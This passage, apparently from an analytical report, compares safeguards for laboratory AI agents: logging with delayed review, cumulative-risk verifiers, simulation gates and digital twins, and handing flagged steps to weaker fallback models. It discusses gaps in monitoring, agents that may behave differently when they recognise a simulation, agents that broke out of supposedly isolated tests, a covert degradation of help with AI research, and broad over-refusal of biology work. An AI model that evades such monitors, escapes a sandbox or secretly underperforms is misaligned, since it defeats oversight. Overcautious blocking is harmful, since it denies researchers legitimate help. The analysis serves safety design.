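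OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the misalignment monitor intervenes. This limitation is more serious in a laboratory than in an office, because pausing a conversation does not recall a parcel or cool a flask, and a robot may keep running a script it already has. The pause would also have to apply to the equipment and leave it in a safe state.

### How much a reviewer can still prevent

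The harm that remains after logging depends mainly on a race between the reviewer and the irreversible step. Let *t* be the time from the flagged action to that step, *m* the mean time until a review is finished, and *q* the chance that the review recognises a real hazard. If review times follow an exponential distribution, a review finishes within time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−t/m). It prevents the harm only if it finishes in time and also recognises the hazard, so the surviving share of harm is

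s = 1 − q(1 − e^(−t/m))

Suppose that *q* is 0.8 and *m* is 4 hours, both invented figures. If an order ships in 72 hours, the review will almost certainly finish in time, and *s* is about 0.20, almost entirely because the reviewer fails to recognise some hazards. If a reaction starts in 10 minutes, the review has a 4 percent chance of finishing in time, and *s* is about 0.97.

The table gives *s* for other review times, with *q* still at 0.8.

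| Flagged action | Time to the irreversible step | Mean review time 1 minute | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing a result to the user | None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Starting a reaction | 10 minutes | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Queuing a robot run for the night | 12 hours | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Ordering a material | 72 hours | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

To halve the harm from the reaction, the laboratory would need a mean review time of about 10 minutes. A model could manage that at night, though it might recognise fewer hazards than a person would. A model that recognises only half of the hazards but takes a minute on average would cut *s* to 0.50 for the reaction, compared with 0.97 for a person. For the order, a person would do better, with an *s* of 0.20 compared with the model's 0.50. A laboratory could sensibly have a model read everything immediately and a person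 reread the slower items.

The exponential distribution is convenient, but it ignores reviewers' working hours. It implies that a flag that has already waited three hours is no closer to review than a new one and, with a mean of 4 hours, that about 5 percent of reviews take more than 12 hours. Suppose the agent places an order at six on Friday evening and the supplier ships it at noon on Saturday. The formula gives an *s* of about 0.21, but if nobody reads flags until Monday, the true value is 1. A laboratory that has timed its own reviews should replace the exponential term with the share that finished within *t*.

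These differences change when logging is worth choosing. In the comparison above, logging had an *s* of 0.9, which here means an irreversible step about half an hour away. If *s* were 0.20, as it is for the 72-hour order, and everything else stayed the same, logging would be worth choosing over an approved plan until the possible loss reached about 2,800 hours of work, instead of 353.

### Hazards spread over harmless-looking steps

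A reviewer with a full log can catch problems that a check on single actions would miss. For example, one command might put a flammable solvent on the robot's deck, and another, 20 steps later, might turn on the heater next to it. Both commands are routine, so a monitor that checks them separately would probably flag neither.

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system that builds on SafeScientist, an earlier research agent with separate safety filters at four stages: forming an idea, experimenting, writing and reviewing. In SafeScientist, a warning at one stage did not reach the next. SciTrace addresses this by adding a cumulative risk state, a running record of every warning in the project, with five levels from "safe" to "block". The level is set by the worst warning so far, and certain combinations, such as a dual-use topic together with a hazardous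 synthesis, raise it by one.

A second component, the verifier, reads each proposed tool call and the history of earlier calls before the call runs. It adds 0.4 points if the user's request is harmful, 0.4 if the call is part of a dangerous sequence, and up to 0.2 if the call is unsafe in itself. The call goes ahead if the total is below 0.4. The agent has to switch to a safer alternative if the total is from 0.4 to 0.5, and the verifier blocks the call if it is above 0.5. A safe call that is part of a dangerous sequence scores exactly 0.4 when the request is harmless, so the agent has to change that step but can continue the project.

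In one test case, the agent had to design a faster drug trial for transplant patients. It searched the literature, modelled a range of doses and generated a protocol, and SafeScientist's monitor approved all three calls. Together, the calls produced a trial with rapidly rising doses, no drug-free periods and only monthly check-ups. SciTrace's verifier added drug-free periods and weekly check-ups to the protocol and lowered the maximum dose.

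The full test used 240 risky research tasks and 120 tasks about risky tool use, divided equally among six fields. With Qwen2.5-72B as the underlying model, Swaminathan and colleagues found 80 tasks in which SafeScientist had approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole run unsafe. The verifier flagged at least one call in 63 of the 80, or 78.8 percent. It caught 15 of 18 tasks in biology and 13 of 16 in chemistry, but only 9 of 14 in information science. One miss there involved three database queries that together exposed employees' pay.

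The verifier accounted for most of the improvement. SafeScientist alone had a safe tool-call rate of 78.1 percent. Adding only the reasoning step, which carries warnings forward in a cumulative risk state, raised the rate to 79.2 percent. Adding only the verifier, which reads the history of calls, raised it to 89.7 percent, and adding both raised it to 92.5 percent.

The 78.8 percent comes from a verifier that acts before each call, so it does not measure how well logging works. A reviewer who read the same history an hour later might recognise just as many of the sequences but would stop fewer of them. The figure is evidence about *q* in the formula, and it is close to the assumed 0.8. It may be optimistic for a real laboratory, since the 80 runs averaged 3.5 tool calls and none had more than seven. GPT-4o's judgments are also imperfect. In an informal check on 60 tasks, its scores correlated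 with human labels at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry and about 0.62 in physics and materials science.

Every task in the test was risky, so the results provide very little evidence about false positives. False positives could be a particular problem for the cumulative risk state, because its overall level follows the worst warning and never falls. One mistaken warning about the yeast project at the idea stage would count against every later step. The checks also made each run take 37 to 44 percent longer. An asynchronous reader would avoid that delay, but some harmful calls would run before it finished.

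### Logs that nobody reads

*La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports a session in which a laboratory agent made 148 calls to language models and 214 calls to tools in 2 hours and 38 minutes, at a total cost of $15.45. The models took in 7.75 million tokens (pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word), much of it presumably the same context sent again with each call. This much text takes up a few tens of megabytes, so storage costs little unless the laboratory also keeps video or large instrument files.

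The main burden of logging is reading the log. The models in that session wrote 97,000 tokens, or roughly 73,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly five hours, almost twice as long as the session, so people can realistically read only what a monitor picks out.

Even that may be too much. At Astra's error rates from the earlier example, a monitor flags about 4.8 percent of actions, or about 10 in a session of this size. If each flag takes three minutes, a reviewer can review 160 flags in an eight-hour day, enough for about 16 sessions. At 20 sessions a day, the backlog would grow by about 45 flags a day. After two working weeks, a new flag would wait nearly three working days, and by then the supplier may have shipped the order that had looked easy to cancel.

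Since only about 1 flag in 58 would be right, a busy reviewer also has a good reason to stop reading them. Nobody seems to have measured how often laboratories leave such flags unread. If nobody reads a flag, *s* is 1. An unread flag does nothing to prevent an accident, but the log may still help investigators find the cause and prevent the next one.

### Keeping unpublished research confidential

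A log detailed enough for a safety reviewer is also valuable to a competitor. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's messages and tool calls can reveal which hypotheses and conditions a laboratory is exploring, which could cost the laboratory scientific priority or a commercial advantage. A series of messages can reveal the aim of the whole project even if each one is innocuous on its own. SciTrace relies on this to find hazards, so a laboratory that removes the connections between steps to protect its plans also makes the log less useful for safety.

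Kotevska and colleagues recommend specifying who may see which information, and through which channel. An audit log can prove compliance to a reviewer but leak ideas if somebody later copies it into a general analytics system. Their paper presents an argument and a worked scenario, but does not measure how often laboratories lose ideas this way.

Anthropic's customers have already objected to this kind of retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode agreements in which Anthropic had promised to keep nothing, though Anthropic said it would use the data only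 for safety and log all human access. From autumn 2026, Anthropic is phasing in a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

Because OpenAI has kept its zero-retention commitments, it cannot always explain in detail why its monitor paused or ended a conversation. A scientist deciding whether to resume may therefore have less information.

Running the agent in-house avoids sending the research to a provider. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) warns that researchers who do this have to accept weaker agents and may need computing hardware that many laboratories lack. They would also have to supply their own monitor and reviewers.

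## Running the action in a sandbox or a simulation first

If a robot will start a reaction in ten minutes, logging the action gives a reviewer almost no time to stop it. Running the flagged step in software first lets the laboratory check for problems before anything physical happens, and usually delays an honest researcher by minutes rather than days. This works best against mechanical faults such as spills and collisions. It does little about a dangerous design, because simulating the design does not make it safer.

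### Dry runs, digital twins, imitated tools and sandboxes

Dry runs differ in how much they check. Opentrons' *Using Python In Protocols*, documentation for a common brand of liquid-handling robot, describes a simulator that prints every action a script would cause and stops if it meets an error. Agilent's *Simulating the protocol run* describes one that also tests the schedule, which can reveal deadlocks, where machines wait for each other indefinitely, and plates that wait for different lengths of time at a step that should treat them identically. According to UniteLabs' *Simulation*, the company's dry run tracks the volume in every well and catches attempts to overfill a well or pipette without a tip, but it cannot tell whether the arm will hit something.

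A digital twin is a software copy of the real laboratory, kept up to date by sensor readings and command records. A simple dry run may assume a full bottle of reagent every time, whereas a twin starts from the amount the last experiment left.

A language model can also imitate a tool. For example, when the agent sends an order to what looks like a supplier's website, the model writes the confirmation that a supplier might send. A laboratory can use this method to see what the agent would do next with almost any tool, without building a simulator. But the model's replies are plausible guesses. If it imitates a plate reader, the instrument that measures growth in each well, it could return smooth growth curves for a protocol that would have killed every cell. This method may expose a badly behaved agent, but it cannot show that an experiment is safe.

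A sandbox runs real code on an isolated computer. The yeast agent could run its curve-fitting program there on a copy of the data, with no network connection and no access to the ordering system. The results are real, and a bug can damage only the copy. This works only if the isolation holds, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in supposedly isolated tests had reached real systems.

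### A yeast plate at the gate

A simulation becomes a safeguard when the laboratory blocks every command to the robot until a simulated run has passed. Letting the agent decide whether to simulate is less reliable. In ABC-Bench, scripts succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulated tests, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always use its simulator to check its work.

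Suppose the monitor flags the brewers' protocol for measuring how much acid yeast can survive. The gate receives the robot's script, the current contents and position of every container, a description of each machine's capabilities, and the laboratory's safety limits. The script puts 100 microlitres of growth medium into each of 96 wells, adds acid at a range of doses, adds yeast and moves the plate to an incubator. The simulation runs the commands in order and updates the volumes and positions after each one.

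| Check | What the simulation finds | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volumes | The trough holds 9 millilitres of medium and the plate needs 9.6, so the robot would draw air from the 91st well onwards | The agent revises the script to refill the trough |
| Temperature | The incubator is set to 30°C, and the laboratory's ceiling is 45°C | The step passes |
| Collisions | The arm reaches the incubator while its door is shut | The agent adds a command to open the door |
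| Known incompatibilities | Leftover acid would go into a waste bottle that holds an incompatible cleaning fluid | The agent chooses another bottle |
| Missing information | The compatibility table has no entry for one of the supplements | The gate escalates the script to a person |

If every check passes, the gate releases the script, and the robot runs exactly the version that passed. If the script has a correctable error, the gate returns it to the agent with an explanation. The laboratory should limit attempts and escalate after, say, three failures, because an agent can keep adjusting a protocol until it passes without making it safer.

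Passing the simulation resolves a flag only if the simulation can check for the problem that the monitor flagged. A flag about doses that kill cells still needs another response, because the simulation can't check for that.

Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested the revision loop at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Six language models turned written instructions for PCR, a standard method of copying DNA, into commands for several machines. Five of the six left out the commands to open two of the machines before the arm inserted a plate. The simulation stopped when objects collided and returned a message in plain English naming them. GPT-5 passed on its first run, and the others passed the physical checks within three runs.

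The researchers then switched the simulation off and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the errors in its own version of a harder two-plate protocol. The model fixed a scheduling conflict and judged the protocol ready, although the arm would still have pushed plates into closed machines. This was a single test of one model, but it supports using a simulator in addition to an agent's review of its own work.

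One protocol passed the simulation even though Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had left out the step that peels the seal off the plate before the plate reader measures it. PRISM simulates movement but not liquids, chemical reactions or biology, so a researcher reviews every protocol that passes.

### What VERID's gate caught and missed

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026) describes VERID, a digital twin built at Google. Before the robot acts, VERID copies its own current state, runs the proposed commands on the copy and fast-forwards through any waiting. It repeats the check against the live state just before sending the commands, in case something has changed. In supervised runs, the operator's approval covers only the script that VERID has verified.

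The team tested VERID in three case studies, all with food dye and water. In one, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres but the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent then mixed the liquid with seven tips instead.

That avoided the collision but introduced another fault. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside the seven tips, which added about 41 percent to the amount they later delivered. The eighth tip, which had stayed dry, looked faulty by comparison. VERID's simulation does not model such films, and the agent found the cause only through further experiments on the real robot. The result here was a bad measurement, but if the dye had been a potent drug, some wells would have received a much larger dose than the record showed.

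Another case study involved a series of dilutions in which each step should have carried forward half of the dye. The commands passed the gate, but each step carried forward nearly 70 percent because the robot dispensed and mixed at the very bottom of each well, where the dense dye collected. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a person identified the cause from video.

VERID's gate also applies rules about which chemicals are compatible. The case studies used dye and water, which cannot react dangerously, so they don't show how well those rules work. Delley and colleagues have only proposed the biosecurity part, which would track what every mixture came from, recognise protocols that make new DNA or RNA, and send the sequences to a screening service before the robot starts.

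### Safe-SDL and reactions that overheat

*Safe-SDL* (2026) is a framework for self-driving laboratories where a mistake could release a lot of energy. It describes the state of the laboratory as a list of numbers, *x*, such as temperatures, pressures and positions, and defines a function *h*(*x*) that is zero or above when the state is safe. For a reactor with a ceiling of 80°C, *h* could be 80 minus the current temperature. *h* has to stay at or above zero throughout the simulation, because a reaction can overshoot the ceiling and still end at a harmless temperature.

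The framework treats each physical operation like a bank transfer, which either completes in full or does not go through. When the agent submits a request, the software reserves the equipment, records its state, simulates the operation and checks the simulated result against the limits. The hardware acts only after this check, and sensors compare what happens with the prediction. The software then confirms that the equipment has reached the intended state. A failure at the validation or execution stage aborts the operation. Physical work is harder to reverse than a bank transfer, because software cannot undo steps such as mixing two liquids.

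During execution, a controller corrects dangerous commands as little as possible. If the agent issues the command *u*_AI, the controller sends the command *u* that minimizes ‖*u* − *u*_AI‖² among those that would keep *h* from falling too fast. A safe command passes through unchanged. This could help with a drifting temperature, which the laboratory can measure with a sensor and adjust with a heater, but it cannot act on a variable that nobody measures.

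*Safe-SDL* illustrates the gate with an agent that proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The digital twin predicts a spike to 300°C, more than the reactor's cooling can handle, and the gate rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which passes.

The paper calls this a documented intervention, but it presents the case as an illustrated timeline and leaves empirical results from deployments to later versions. It also recommends measuring how often a gate wrongly rejects safe operations, but gives no rate. Its argument for a gate rests partly on LabSafety Bench, a test of whether AI models recognise laboratory hazards. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, which introduces that test, reports that current models are far from reliable enough for safe laboratory operation. This finding is a good reason not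 to depend on the agent's own judgment, but the benchmark does not test Safe-SDL.

### How closely a simulation matches the bench

*SafeLab* compares simulated and physical safety directly. The benchmark simulates 64 laboratory tasks, such as handling liquids and rearranging glassware, and measures whether a robot reaches its goal and whether it stays safe on the way. Across five robot-control policies, the safe success rate was more than 30 percentage points below the overall success rate in every group of tasks. A gate that checked only the final position of the glassware would therefore pass many runs in which the robot had spilled something.

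The researchers then replayed 50 runs on physical equipment. The simulation's safety verdict matched the observed outcome in 43 of them (86 percent). With so few replays, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 74 to 93 percent. That level of agreement is useful for screening but too low for a gate to be the only protection against a serious accident.

Some errors don't show up in a simulation. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that a script can pass the robot maker's simulator, run without an error message and still ruin the experiment, for example by using the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and for the control that should contain no DNA. To catch such errors, they give a language model the script and 22 written rules of good practice. Each of the five models they tried found all 13 errors that the team had planted in a set of 24 protocols.

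Checks done before a run can't detect a pipette tip that falls off during it. AEGIS therefore adds a camera and software that learns what normal pipetting looks like. On recorded runs with a large pipette, the software caught 23 of 36 planted failures and wrongly flagged 6 of 10 normal wells. In live tests, the system paused the robot only if a vision-language model also flagged a failure, and the robot took about 13 seconds to halt. The live system caught a missing tip in all five attempts but, in its default mode, missed incomplete dispensing of water in all five. A flagged protocol that passes simulation may still need a person or an automated system to monitor the run.

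### Hazards that a simulation does not contain

A compatibility table covers only combinations that somebody has entered. If an agent designs a new compound, the table has no record of its toxicity, and a simulator that tracks volumes will treat it like any other liquid. A twin can record that five microlitres of DNA went into a well, but it would need a separate model to predict what a cell will do with that DNA. A twin also has no record of the user's purpose.

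The output of a flagged computational step may itself be the hazard. Simulating a robot protocol is safe because no liquid moves, but a molecular design program produces the same design in a sandbox as it would anywhere else. Although the sandbox can keep the file off the network, harm becomes possible as soon as the user reads the file or the agent uses its contents in a later step.

Running a design step in isolation still has some value, because a monitor can inspect the finished design instead of guessing from the request. The laboratory must keep the output from both the user and the agent until the inspection is over. The inspection only helps if the monitor can recognise a dangerous design, and the laboratory still ends up with a file that would not exist if it had blocked the step.

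An agent that recognises a simulation may also behave differently in it. With VERID, the agent is certain to recognise it, because it requests the simulated run itself. This matters little if the robot will run a fixed list of commands that has already passed, but more if the script can detect which kind of run it is in. UniteLabs notes that most protocols for its software contain a setting that switches between the simulated device and the real one, so a reviewer would have to confirm that the setting changes nothing else. Hsu and colleagues use a cleaner arrangement, in which the control software stays the same and only its connections to the machines change.

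An agent that chooses each step after seeing the last result is harder to test. Its real measurements will differ from the simulated ones, so its later choices may differ too, even if it never notices that it is in a simulation. One successful run in simulation therefore cannot clear the whole project, so the gate has to check each new command before the robot receives it.

### What simulation costs legitimate research

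A basic dry run comes with the robot's software, but a digital twin takes work to build. The PRISM team obtained design files for each robot, added joints and collision shapes, measured the real joints, and wrote software to translate real commands into simulated movements. They also measured the room and placed the virtual robots to match it. Somebody has to update the model whenever the laboratory moves or replaces a machine.

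Computing time varies just as much. *Safe-SDL* expects simple models to check routine operations in under a second and reserves detailed models of heat, flow and reaction rates for novel or extreme conditions. PRISM's simulated robots move in real time, so simulating a long sequence delays the real experiment by about as long as the movements take. VERID fast-forwards its simulation, so an overnight incubation causes much less delay.

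False failures also waste time. Setty and colleagues had labelled 11 protocols correct, but two turned out to contain errors, leaving nine. With the written rules, the five language models each wrongly flagged one to three of those nine. Without the rules, four of the models wrongly flagged six to eight, and Claude Opus 4 flagged three. One persistent false alarm concerned an unusual but valid way of changing tips. Physical simulation has the same difficulty, although these models were only reading code. UniteLabs leaves physics out of its dry run because an inaccurate physics model gives false confidence and an overly cautious one gives false alarms.

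Even a perfect simulation yields no new data about yeast. The brewers cannot learn which amino acid helps until the gate releases the protocol, and an agent that needs the result to plan its next experiment must also wait. Simulated readings also need clear labels, or the agent may later treat them as measurements.

The cost formula gives a rough idea of when simulation is worth this trouble. Suppose that handling each flag takes six minutes of a scientist's time, that benign work loses half an hour on average, and that simulation fails to prevent a fifth of the harm. These values are invented, like those for the other responses. If 1.73 percent of flags are right, as in the Astra example, simulation has a lower expected cost than logging when the possible loss exceeds about 45 hours of work, and a lower expected cost than an approved plan when the possible loss is below about 2,500 hours.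 Building a twin changes these thresholds only slightly if the laboratory uses it often. For example, 200 hours of construction spread over 1,000 flags would raise the lower threshold from about 45 to about 61 hours.

The type of hazard has a larger effect. If half the expected harm comes from information the simulation cannot contain, the share of harm that gets through rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Leaving out the work of building it, simulation then has the lowest expected total in hours of the three options only for losses between about 100 and 500 hours.

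## Handing the flagged step to a less capable model

A laboratory can hand a flagged step to a weaker fallback model. This is useful for dangerous designs, which a simulation can't make safe. An honest researcher still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and a malicious user gets less help than the stronger model would have given.

The substitute may be safer because it is too weak to give dangerous uplift, meaning help beyond what the user could get without it, or because it is less likely than a stronger model to pursue its own aims. The second reason matters when the concern is the agent rather than the user. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 rely on the first, and the company and outside testers have published enough about them to give a rough idea of this response's drawbacks and the risk that remains.

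### How the Fable 5 fallback works

Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has looser safeguards and is available only to approved organisations.

The monitors on Fable are classifiers, small AI systems trained to recognise certain kinds of content. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains what happens when one blocks a request. The software runs the request again on an Opus model (Opus 5 for biology and chemistry), which answers in the same conversation. The user sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Opus handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

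Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message and try Fable again or send it to a weaker model. Programs that use Fable through the API don't switch models automatically unless the customer has set up a fallback. Without one, the program receives a reply that includes a reason for stopping.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memory. A research agent can therefore trigger one by reading a paper it has just downloaded, even if nobody has asked it anything unusual.

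### From a near-total block to a narrower one

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the reasons. The company's tests indicated that Fable could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A broad classifier let people in other fields start using Fable at once, but it produced many false positives for biologists. Flagged requests initially went to Opus 4.8. Some users also reported that benign sessions stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*.

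As a safeguard in another field, Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 identify requests related to developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologised within days and changed the safeguard so that flagged requests fell back to Opus 4.8 and users were notified.

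Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it, whereas an invisible one can be targeted more narrowly and so produce very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off.

A hidden switch could do particular damage in a laboratory. If a weaker model chose the yeast agent's doses without the brewers knowing, they might blame a failed experiment on the amino acid and record a false result. If the switch were visible, they would at least know which step to repeat. Users can also remain distrustful after the safeguard is gone. After Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, some users again accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that a company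 spokesman denied this but acknowledged that Anthropic had degraded answers about AI research during Fable 5's first two days.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It then retrained the classifier on new data generated from those rules. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products. Far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and textbook biology now reached Fable. Virology, toxicology and molecular design requests still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

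That restriction has since loosened but remains in place. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 40 percent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the classifiers still block most biology research tasks and send them to Opus 5, though organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through a verification program.

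### The safety margin and the missing miss rate

Anthropic illustrates the August change with a diagram that arranges requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use research in between. The classifier sends every request on the harmful side of a boundary to Opus. Anthropic sets this boundary some way inside the benign region, so the classifier also blocks a band of requests that are very likely harmless. Classifiers make mistakes, but with this safety margin, a dangerous request that looks a little more innocent than it is will probably still be blocked.

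At launch, the margin included a wide range of ordinary biology. The update moved the boundary closer to the dual-use region and, according to Anthropic, made the classifier better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. Moving the boundary alone would let through more hazardous requests along with the benign ones, whereas a more accurate classifier can let through more benign requests without letting through more hazardous ones. The 85 percent figure combines the effects of both changes.

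The drop in fallbacks also provides almost no evidence about missed hazards, because hazards are rare. Suppose that 10,000 biology requests include 10 hazardous ones and that the old classifier sent all 10,000 to Opus. If the new classifier sends 1,500, including all 10 hazards, fallbacks fall by 85 percent. If it misses five of the hazards but changes nothing else, it sends 1,495, and fallbacks fall by 85.05 percent. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content, but the announcement gives no miss rate. The miss rate matters because a fallback limits uplift only on requests that the classifier catches, and Fable answers the rest with its full capabilities.

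False positives are also hard to judge from the announcement. The 85 percent is an average over Anthropic's products, where many biology questions presumably concern health or homework. A virology group whose requests are still blocked may have noticed no improvement. If the launch classifier blocked nearly every biology request and the mix of questions has stayed the same, about 15 in 100 still fell back after August. The November change would bring that to about 9 in 100, provided Fable 5.1 began at the August rate. Anthropic says on its help page that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it gives no figures. To discourage coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for biology refusals even when the model has produced no output, so customers also pay for false positives.

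### How much weaker the substitute is

The burden on an honest biologist depends on how much the two models differ in capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 in automated tests of chemical and biological capability, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still considers Mythos 5 stronger in this domain, based on additional evidence. A second help page, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, says Fable's advantage is in long, real-world tasks that lead to new discoveries.

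If that is right, the effect of a switch depends on how much of a project Opus takes over. When it takes over a single calculation or plate layout, honest and malicious scientists both probably lose little. Handing over a whole research project would set both back further.

An exercise with expert teams gives a rough estimate of the gap on longer work. The system card for the November models, quoted by the blog thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes teams who used Mythos 5.2 on scenarios that included one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days, or 56 percent as much help by this measure. The gap is probably wider for a Fable user, because biology requests fall back to the older Opus 5. But the day counts are estimates,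 and no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Outside evaluators could not measure the gap directly because the classifiers stopped Fable from answering the relevant questions and Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes their attempts soon after the launch. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the company's tasks, mostly in science, and published a blended score. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

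Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The overall index was nearly the same in both, at 75.14 and 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18 percent with the fallback and 55.56 percent without it. That difference of almost 38 points is good evidence that, at least on exam questions, a fallback gives honest users many of the correct answers they would lose under a hard block. It doesn't show how much better Fable itself would have done on the questions it refused.

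### Switching models in the middle of a run

A switch puts more work at risk when a research agent has been running for hours than when someone asks a single exam question. The closest evidence comes from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results. Its evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35 percent of the tasks and that the system switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. According to The Batch, the pass rate was 22.8 percent for tasks Fable completed alone, 17.6 percent for tasks that involved a switch, and 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8 working alone.

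Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggest that the tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards were not simply harder. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent of the tasks that Fable completed alone and 24.0 percent of the full set. The figures are not entirely consistent, though. Fable's overall pass rate was 22.0 percent, which one would expect if about 15 percent of tasks had switched. The evaluators may have counted some of the refused tasks differently.

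Switching models appears to reduce performance less in programming. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Fable's system card, reports that 20.9 percent of trials on Terminal-Bench, a coding test, switched to a less capable model partway through, yet Fable scored only slightly below Mythos on almost every coding test.

Anthropic's switch also lasts beyond the flagged step. Opus continues the conversation, and if the user returns to Fable, the flagged text is still there and may set off the classifier again. Suppose a harmless run has 50 steps and a false-flag rate of 4.7 percent per step, as in the earlier Astra example. If only the flagged steps were handed over, the weaker model would do two or three of the 50 on average. If the first flag hands over everything that follows, the weaker model does about 32 on average. With 85 percent fewer false flags, it would still do about eight. In practice,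 flags cluster, so some projects would keep the stronger model throughout while others would lose it almost immediately.

A laboratory that builds its own agent could return control to the stronger model after each flagged step. This would preserve more of an honest scientist's project, but it would also let a malicious user keep the stronger model for every step the monitor doesn't flag. The user could also benefit from the stronger model's work after the switch, because a fallback model that takes over partway through receives the conversation so far, including any plan the stronger model has written. Carrying out a good plan may take much less skill than devising one.

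The timing of a switch matters more when the agent is running equipment. If Fable stops in the API, the program receives the reason for stopping in a reply with status code 200, which normally means success. An agent harness that checks only the status code could treat this as a finished answer while live cells wait in an incubator. The laboratory should therefore set up the fallback before the run and decide what state the equipment must end in if both models refuse. It should also record which model performed each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

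### Whether the weaker model makes more laboratory errors

No published test seems to compare Fable with an Opus model on laboratory equipment, and evidence from other models is mixed. Only GPT-5 passed the PRISM simulation on its first run, but the older OpenAI model in the ABC-Bench robot trial handled a well-documented DNA kit without a failure. A fallback model may be adequate for a standard protocol but much less reliable when the step involves several machines or an unfamiliar method.

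General accuracy is not a sufficient guide either. Anthropic found that Opus 5 is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but makes slightly more false factual claims and sometimes states an answer confidently when it is unsure. In a laboratory, confidently giving a wrong concentration is more dangerous than admitting doubt. In the expert exercise, Anthropic also observed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the stronger model, Mythos 5.2, such as overestimating how new a minor variation was.

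Whether to switch models should depend on why the monitor flagged the step. If the user may be seeking dangerous knowledge, a weaker model may reduce the harm. If the problem is a flammable solvent next to a heater, a weaker model might repeat the mistake or add another. Switching also creates an agent that the laboratory may never have tested. It would have to test the harness with each model separately and with a switch partway through.

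### Why the fallback model needs safeguards of its own

An Opus model is weaker than Fable but could still do harm. Anthropic uses two thresholds to classify the chemical and biological risk from its models. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic results. A model at CB-2 can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

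Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. The company says it is hard to be fully confident that a model has passed the CB-1 threshold, and applies the label as a precaution because Opus 5 is more capable than earlier models that already have it. The same reasoning applies to Opus 5.5, which is more capable still. Anthropic therefore protects Opus 5 with real-time classifiers, controls on who may receive exemptions, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security against model theft. It describes the remaining catastrophic risk as low but not negligible.

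Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, and thezvi agrees. The November fallback therefore hands work from one model to another on the same side of both thresholds. It may still reduce help with difficult, original work. Anthropic assumes that Opus could already help with a known weapon, so most of the protection in that case has to come from the safeguards on Opus.

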